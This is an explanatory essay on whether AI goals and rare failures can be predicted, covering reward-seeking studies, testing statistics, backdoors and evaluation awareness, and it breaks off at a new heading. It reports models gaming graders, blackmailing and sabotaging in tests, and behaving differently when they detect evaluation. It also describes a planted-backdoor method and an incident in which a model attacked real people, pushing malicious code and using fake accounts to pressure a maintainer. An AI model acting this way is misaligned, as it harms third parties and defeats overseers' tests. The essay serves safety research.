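On one view, a goal is just a summary of what the system tends to do. Rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. To know whether a system wants to hurt people, you would then have to know whether it does hurt people, which is what you were trying to predict. On another view, the system acquires its goal in training. A robot that learns to find a red square in a maze might have learned to solve mazes or to like red floors. If it likes red floors and somebody gives it red paint, it may paint every floor it can reach. Finding out which goal it learned seems to require predicting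 what it will do. The third possibility is that engineers build the goal in directly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this would solve the problem, but consider such goals "a technological fantasy" for the kinds of system now being trained.

The charge of circularity seems too strong even on the first view. Astronomers work out a planet's mass from how its moons have moved, then use the mass to predict how the moons will move next year. The mass is a compact description that lets them infer future behaviour from past behaviour. But as with any track record, the description may stop working when the situation changes, so watching the robot in a hundred more mazes won't reveal what it does with paint.

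Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, more ambitiously, that no simple procedure could predict with certainty whether an AI's decisions would be safe. If one existed, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and know the result of its deliberation without deliberating. They consider this impossible because the result depends on actually weighing the reasons. They admit that they cannot derive this crucial premise from first principles, and it also looks false for the kind of prediction needed for safety. Someone choosing between pasta and ratatouille may not know which they will pick, but they know before deliberating that they won't pick drain cleaner.

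Another way to answer the circularity objection is to look inside the network. *Interpretability* researchers study the numbers in a network to work out how it produces its outputs. If the network represents its goal somewhere, they might find it before the system does any harm. Højmark and colleagues describe some encouraging results from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping to cause the behaviour.

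Still, a network can represent something without pursuing it, just as a student can know who marks the exam without caring only about the mark. To identify the network's goal, researchers would need to know how it would use each such representation in new situations. The two best-known groups working towards a full account have both moved to narrower problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully.

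Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. One is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These reasons don't imply that a full account is impossible, but anyone who has to decide in the next year or two whether to run a system cannot count on interpretability researchers to tell them its goal.

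Knowing how a system was trained offers another way out of the circle. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", which include possible motives. Patterns gain influence when the behaviour they produce earns reward, and some are more likely than others at the start. The post compares this to Bayesian updating, in which a person assigns each hypothesis a starting probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. A developer can diagram the causes of that reward and ask which motives would lead an agent to earn it.

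Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that a model is trying to write good code rather than just please its grader. If both motives always earn the same reward, training doesn't change these odds. But suppose the grader sometimes gives full marks to bad code, and each mistake doubles the odds in favour of the grader-pleasing motive. After four mistakes, the odds are 16 to 9 that the model is trying to please its grader. A developer who knew the starting odds and the number of mistakes could work this out without observing the finished model. In practice, developers know neither number very well, and their list of possible motives may be incomplete.

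### Evidence from 2026 on training and goals

One way to distinguish two goals that normally coincide is to observe the system in a situation where they conflict. For example, a thermostat set to 20°C controls the temperature of its sensor, which is usually close to that of the room. If you hold a hot cup of tea beside it, the heating goes off even though the room is cold.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did something similar to language models by changing the models' beliefs. They wanted to measure *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. The boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect reward was reward hacking, but it wasn't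 reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A model that considers cheating on its tests but refrains because a grader might notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

The experimenters took two copies of the same model and trained each a little further on about 9,200 invented documents, such as company memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and the users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The styles were mostly matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model shows feature $f$ after reading that the grader likes it and the other party doesn't, the measure is

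$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A large positive result means the model follows the grader's taste over the other party's. The documents had to give the grader and another party conflicting tastes because earlier models, when told only about one party's taste, had inferred that everyone shared it. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of a simple statement in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test.

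They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to copies saved at successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later copies sided with the grader more, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

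In the most worrying test, the model could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty, a late copy broke the promise 87% of the time. With the preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. An early copy's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

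This is good evidence that training can move a model's goals in a direction its developers did not choose, and that experiments can detect the change. It is weaker evidence about finished products, since the o3 copies had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two training runs differ in so many ways that the failed replication does not show which difference matters.

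Other researchers have tried to instil good goals and see how far they carry over. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down the chance to do something unethical, in situations much like the ones where the model had misbehaved. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When they rewrote the transcripts so that the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

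They then got the same improvement from quite different transcripts, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. This took 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 85 million for the data that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19%.

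In another experiment, training on invented documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of this material resembled the tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations like the blackmail test and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

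So some training does carry over, but Kutasov and colleagues were repeatedly surprised by which kinds. They tried many datasets and kept the ones that worked, which is a sensible way to improve a model but a poor basis for predicting how an untried model will behave. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had some success with reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness, in realistic situations from health, science and education. The improvement spread to other domains and held up under later training on harmful behaviour. Lindsey was more pessimistic in December, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible, because training can carry over to several tests and still fail in many untested situations.

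A theory of which traits spread during training would help developers predict the result without trying everything first. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed total amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

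*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. A habit such as running right earns reward only in levels where the coin is on the right, whereas working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward everywhere. Even if this reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in the toy model's training makes it dominant by the end.

This is awkward for developers, because Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied data made good behaviour carry over better. Both results may be right. Varied data weakens habits that work in only a few situations, but those habits could be replaced by either real concern for the user or a general skill at pleasing graders. If the graders make few mistakes, these two will get nearly the same training score.

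## Testing for rare failures

Developers can also predict failures by running the system many times, recording how often it does harm, and expecting about the same rate in use. Assume for now that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will later face, that each test is independent of the others, and that the system never acts differently because it has recognised a test. Even under these generous assumptions, tests that find no harm can easily miss rare failures.

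### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time somebody uses it. It passes one test with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen $n$ clean tests can ask how large $p$ could be before such a run became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the borderline value of $p$ satisfies

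$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, $n$ tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

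| Clean tests | Failure rate they still allow | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system that has passed 10,000 tests may never fail, but one that would fail 100,000 times a day still has a 37% chance of passing them all. A single failure during testing raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

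The requirement is much stricter if the failure must never happen. The chance of any failure across all $N$ uses is at most 1% only if the failure rate is below about $0.01/N$. Showing this takes $300N$ tests without a failure, or 300 for every use.

Testers know something about how the developers built the system, and this prior knowledge helps, but it has to supply most of their confidence that the system won't fail. If a tester starts out thinking every failure rate is equally likely and then sees $n$ clean tests, the probability that the next $n$ uses are also clean is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or about one half. Any confidence much above that has to come from something other than the tests.

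Running three billion tests on a chatbot may be feasible. At a tenth of a cent per short answer, they would cost $3 million. If each test were a long task costing $10, the total would be $30 billion.

### What aviation engineers found

Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for commercial aircraft, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if its probability is below one in a billion per flight-hour. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses this target as an analogy but warns against copying the number, because AI has no comparable accident statistics or settled list of ways to fail, and its conditions of use keep changing.

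Engineers have long known that they can't show such a rate for software by testing it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than 10 copies.

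They also looked at a popular shortcut. Programmers repeatedly test a program until it fails and fix the bug. A *reliability growth model* then extrapolates from how quickly failures are becoming rarer. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first bug was fixed, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. The trend fitted a simple curve fairly well. But according to the curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough to fly, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model predicts the failure rate from past failures, so using it still requires testing long enough to observe them.

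Systems that act rarely and are quick to test are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. Language models resemble this case in one respect, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. With a highly superhuman system, checking may be the harder part, because a harmful plan that looks harmless will pass.

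Aircraft hardware can reach a failure rate of one in a billion hours through redundancy. If three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Engineers can easily measure each computer's failure rate and multiply the three rates together, so they don't have to test for a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue that this method doesn't work for software. Teams who write separate versions of a program may make mistakes that show up on the same inputs, and checking that they don't would take as much testing as measuring the one-in-a-billion rate directly. Copies of one neural network are even less independent, because they share every weight.

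Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ultra-high reliability in the same year. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their conclusion alongside a warning in the engineering standard IEC 61508 that statistical testing can hardly ever demonstrate such reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels that anyone can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest". Aircraft software may well be reliable enough to meet the target, but black-box testing can't show that it is.

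### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Recording only whether a test passed or failed loses information. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one test might still comply once in every 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*. They could often calculate it without waiting for the model to comply, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a harmful sentence gives the chance that the model would write that sentence.

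Their forecasts extrapolate from the worst queries in the test set. Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the worst 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the worst 1 in 1,000 of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It would then be about 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer who had seen only refusals could therefore predict that, among 100,000 users, somebody would probably find wording that works about once in 60 tries.

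Jones and colleagues fitted a line through the ten highest elicitation probabilities, after taking logarithms twice. They took the shape of the curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs.

The tests used requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In the wider set of experiments, which included test sets as small as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error there was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

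Jones and colleagues also forecast how often instructions from an app developer, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks the safe answer may still act differently during a task.

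This improves on the rule of three, which can't predict a failure that nobody has seen. But the method works only if danger builds up gradually. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a query contains a certain password. The ten worst queries without the password would show no sign of the problem, and a line fitted to them would wrongly predict that the model is safe. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a longer forecast would have taken millions or billions of queries. They expect the trend to continue beyond that, but people who fitted reliability growth curves also expected their trends to continue.

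### Making rare failures common

Testers can also make failures more common during testing and then correct the estimate. Suppose that 1 in a million queries contains some rare word, and the model fails on 10% of those queries and no others. The true failure rate is 1 in 10 million, so plain sampling would need about 10 million queries to find a single failure. The tester instead writes 1,000 queries, half of which contain the word, and about 50 fail. Queries with the word are 500,000 times more common in this test than in normal use, so each failure counts as only 1/500,000 of a failure. Fifty such failures in 1,000 queries give an estimated rate of 1 in 10 million, which matches the true rate.

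This is *importance sampling*. For ordinary queries drawn with probability $p(x)$ and altered ones drawn with probability $q(x)$, the rule is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = E_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]$ is 1 if the model fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't.

The tester has to know which queries might cause failures, though. Suppose a second word, just as rare, also causes failures, and the altered queries contain it only once in a billion. The tester will almost certainly miss it and report half the true failure rate, with no sign that anything is wrong. If the word does appear and the model fails, that failure gets a weight of 1,000, and the estimated rate jumps to about 100%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and treats it as a central difficulty in choosing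 the altered distribution.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the first systematic comparison of methods for estimating these probabilities. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them eight kinds of random text, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens whose probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

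Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for text likely to produce the token. The other two did not search for such text, but extrapolated from the model's *activations*, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. The better of these split each set of activations into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, which produced 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 runs. Importance sampling performed best, followed by recombining activations. The other extrapolation method was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

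Wu and Hilton still thought that the internal methods were worth pursuing. Their example was a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function in cryptography. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, so importance sampling would find nothing. But anyone who knows that the function scrambles its inputs thoroughly can estimate the probability of that output as about 1 in $2^{256}$ without finding such an input.

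The ranking is also less certain than it looked. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a real tester wouldn't know those probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and so estimated the probability as zero. Recombining activations overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, because it wrongly treated the parts it recombined as independent.

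Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages. It generates many sets of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes random variations on them and repeats. If a tenth pass each of nine stages, the estimate is $0.1^9$, or 1 in a billion. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than the older internal method's, but they varied more and some were far too low. Which method is better depends on which errors matter. When underestimates were penalised heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. That scoring seems right for someone deciding whether to run a dangerous system, for whom an estimate of zero is the worst error.

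All of this concerns single tokens from models far smaller than any in commercial use, but researchers have since moved on to full answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, drew 1,000 answers per query from the altered model, and reweighted them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful one. Their errors were much lower than with plain sampling, and the advantage grew as the harmful answers got rarer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to shift effort towards promising answers while the model is still writing them. In February 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* described the field as "still in its infancy", which seems fair, since no method yet guarantees that it has covered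 every way to fail.

### Estimating without running the network

You can work out that the average total of two dice is 7 without rolling them thousands of times. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to do something similar for neural networks by calculating a network's failure rate directly from its weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of what this could achieve. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Measuring each condition separately takes about 3 million samples in all, and multiplying the three probabilities gives $10^{-18}$. Plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$ samples. As with the flight computers, the calculation depends on independence. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability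 is 1 in a million, a trillion times higher. The researchers hope to learn how such conditions are related from an "explanation" of the network's structure, written in a formal language for an algorithm to read. The explanation could be as long and as unreadable to a person as the network itself.

Their main result so far, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), is for simple, untrained networks with random weights and random inputs. Their algorithm estimates a network's average output without running the network on any inputs. It starts with a summary of the inputs that includes their averages, how much they vary together, and finer details about the shape of their distribution. It then calculates how each layer changes the summary, until it has a summary of the outputs.

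Wu and colleagues compared the algorithm with plain sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. Both methods used about the same amount of computing, enough for 5,695 samples. Events rarer than 1 in 5,695 will usually not appear in that many samples. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000, and it beat the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

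The method works less well on deeper networks. When estimating average outputs, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

Training is the bigger obstacle. The details that the summary leaves out are mostly small in a random network, but training can make a few of them very important, and the algorithm can't identify which ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case in a proof by induction. The next step is to extend it to trained networks, which will probably be much harder. The researchers conjecture that a method that uses a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, provided that it also has information about how training produced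 the weights. This conjecture, which they admit is bold, would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. In *returning to arc*, the organisation's new executive director calls the research programme "an ambitious bet". As of late 2026, it can't supply a failure rate for any system that people use.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

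The failures discussed so far are rare by accident. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied failures that somebody hides in a model on purpose. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

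It can do this with a *digital signature*, a cryptographic scheme in which one person holds a secret key for signing messages and anyone can check the signatures. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether the small details of an application form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the company wants; otherwise it decides as usual. Without the secret key, finding an application that triggers the flaw means forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for any model, if forgery is infeasible, no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs will find even one case where the altered model differs from the original.

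If forging a signature is no easier than guessing 128 random bits, the rule of three would require about $10^{39}$ clean tests. Honest customers will never trigger a flaw this rare by chance, but whoever holds the key can trigger it every time. A low failure rate measured on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't protect against someone who can choose the input.

The theorem assumes that the trainer is malicious, that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power, and that certain cryptographic problems are hard, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. It shows that flaws like this can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Training rewards what a model does on its training data, and there is no obvious reason why that would produce a signature checker. But the malicious trainer could be an AI, since a highly superhuman system that helped to train its successor would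 have the access and skill to plant such a flaw.

Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature checker. But for two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to plant a flaw by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Even a tester with the weights, the training data and those random numbers can't efficiently distinguish the tampered network from an untampered one. This also limits what the Alignment Research Center's approach could achieve, because an efficient algorithm that reliably estimated a higher failure rate for the tampered network would detect the tampering, which the theorem rules out. Wu and colleagues expect that handling such networks would require access to the process the adversary used to choose the weights.

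Many attackers can't change the weights or control the random numbers, and can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection. The model has to learn from examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too, so a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the text, the attacker and the defender both succeeded. When it depended on a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance.

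That is reassuring about contaminated data, but the defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of inputs that trigger the flaw, which a tester who has seen no failures does not have.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some defences that don't depend on finding the flaw. A customer can add random noise to each input, which may spoil the signature, but this works only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be. Further training is not a reliable defence, because they showed that the signature version of the flaw can survive it. A trainer could also prove to the customer that it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers it did not choose. That would work for a customer who only needs to rent computers, but it is much harder when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise, because there may be no agreed procedure to check against.

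## When the test differs from the situation that matters

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test from clues such as a steering wheel that never turned. The cars met the legal limits in the laboratory, but on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the law allowed. Repeating the laboratory tests would not have revealed the excess emissions, because the cars would have passed again.

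The rule of three assumes that tests are a random sample of the situations that matter. For an AI system, this can be false in two ways. The system may respond to signs of testing, as the cars did. Or it may later gain abilities or opportunities that it lacked during testing, so that results that were accurate at the time become out of date.

### Two systems with the same test results

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their trick on purpose. A trained network might contain a similar one without anybody knowing. *Evaluation awareness* means that a system's behaviour depends on signs that somebody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a theorem about what tests can establish when this is possible. It makes three assumptions:

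1. The testers see the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The systems that the testers might be dealing with include some that can respond to signs of testing.
3. At least two of these possible systems behave identically throughout the tests but differently somewhere else.

The conclusion is that no test of behaviour alone can show which of those two systems the testers have. To see why, consider the probability that testing system $\theta$ produces a particular transcript $h$ of $n$ messages and responses:

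$$P_\theta(h) = \sum_{s} w(s) \prod_{k=1}^{n} T(m_k \mid c_k)\; R_\theta(r_k \mid c_k, m_k, s).$$

Here $s$ is the signs of testing that the system might detect, and $w(s)$ is their probability. $T$ is the probability that the testers send their $k$th message, $m_k$, given the conversation so far, $c_k$. $R_\theta$ is the probability that the system then gives the response $r_k$, which may depend on the signs. The testers choose their messages in the same way for both systems, and the signs have the same probabilities. Both systems also respond identically throughout the tests, so every factor in the formula is the same for both. The two systems therefore have the same probability of producing any given transcript, and of getting any given score that the testers calculate from the transcripts.

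The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such systems exist. It would hold even without any signs of testing. For example, a calculator checked only on sums below a million might still get a larger one wrong. But when testers sample at random from real use, two systems that often behave differently in use will soon differ in the tests too. Random sampling no longer gives this protection if a sign of testing appears in every test.

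Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which simulated agents must cross a grid without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the safe bridge. One agent always steers away from the lava. Another takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed nine times and the other failed eight times. When the guardrails appeared only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48%.

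If a system gets an amount of information $I$ about whether it is in a test, the probability of any given behaviour can differ between tests and use by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. When the system can tell with certainty, $I is about 0.69$, which makes the limit useless. If $I$ is 0.02, a system that never does harm in tests could do it in up to 20% of uses. To guarantee a difference of less than one in a million with this formula, $I$ would have to be below $5 \times 10^{-13}$, and nobody knows how to measure the information available to a large model anywhere near that precisely.

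Santos-Grueiro also built Chameleon, a language model that behaves like the second agent. He trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to print "REFUSE" when its instructions said it was under evaluation and "COMPLY" when they said it was in real use. This took one ordinary graphics card and a few hundred training steps. When the instructions used the same wording as in training, the model printed the right label for 100% of new requests in both conditions.

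The model did much worse when he reworded the instructions but kept their meaning. It printed the right label in 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Two thirds of the outputs contained no valid label, so much of the drop came from the model no longer following the format. But when it did print a valid label, the label was nearly always "REFUSE". It printed "COMPLY" once across the 1,440 reworded instructions that described real use.

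So Chameleon had learned to react to particular phrases, and probably not to the idea of being in a test. It proves that a language model can have perfect test results and still have a second way of behaving. Santos-Grueiro trained it to do this, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Also, neither of its two labels was harmful. For evidence about models in use, we have to look at how well they recognise tests and what they do when they recognise one.

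### How well current models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anybody. They then measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, which much stronger models have since replaced.

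These scores measure what models can do when asked, and a model that can recognise a test may never consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit, but this assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The average score may also be the wrong measure, because a system waiting for a safe moment to misbehave would only need to identify a few situations that were certainly real.

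Developers also count how often a model writes, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the *system card* (the safety report that comes with a model) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that such remarks were significantly more common than in earlier models. The model's internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects".

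Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the rate of such remarks as in line with previous models. It also reports that in most of the longer coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, the model wrote about a grader that nobody had mentioned. In training tasks meant to improve its conduct, it did so about 5% of the time by the end.

But a model may respond to signs of testing without writing about them. Anthropic looked for this with a tool that turns a model's activations into a description in ordinary English. In one simulation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The model behaved well and kept pointing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool described the conversation as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

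In other transcripts, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had identified the environment as fake, and the model then took an action without permission. Recognising a test can therefore go with bad behaviour as well as good. Anthropic picked out these transcripts because they looked worrying, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

### When real people look like a simulation

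Bad behaviour in an obvious simulation can still matter, because models are not very good at recognising when a situation is real. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave six models logs of real coding sessions, and the models labelled them as tests in about half of their answers. The questions may have made the models more suspicious. Even so, a system that is careless whenever it thinks a situation isn't real could do a lot of damage at that error rate.

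Something like this happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left it with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

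Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So its mistake about the targets looks more like an excuse for attacking than the reason it attacked. The researchers conclude that testers should treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real. They found similar results in other companies' models.

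Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Here the models had a much better reason to think nothing was real. But if a system is safe only when it has correct information about its surroundings, its developer also needs a guarantee that the information is correct.

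### Taking away the signs

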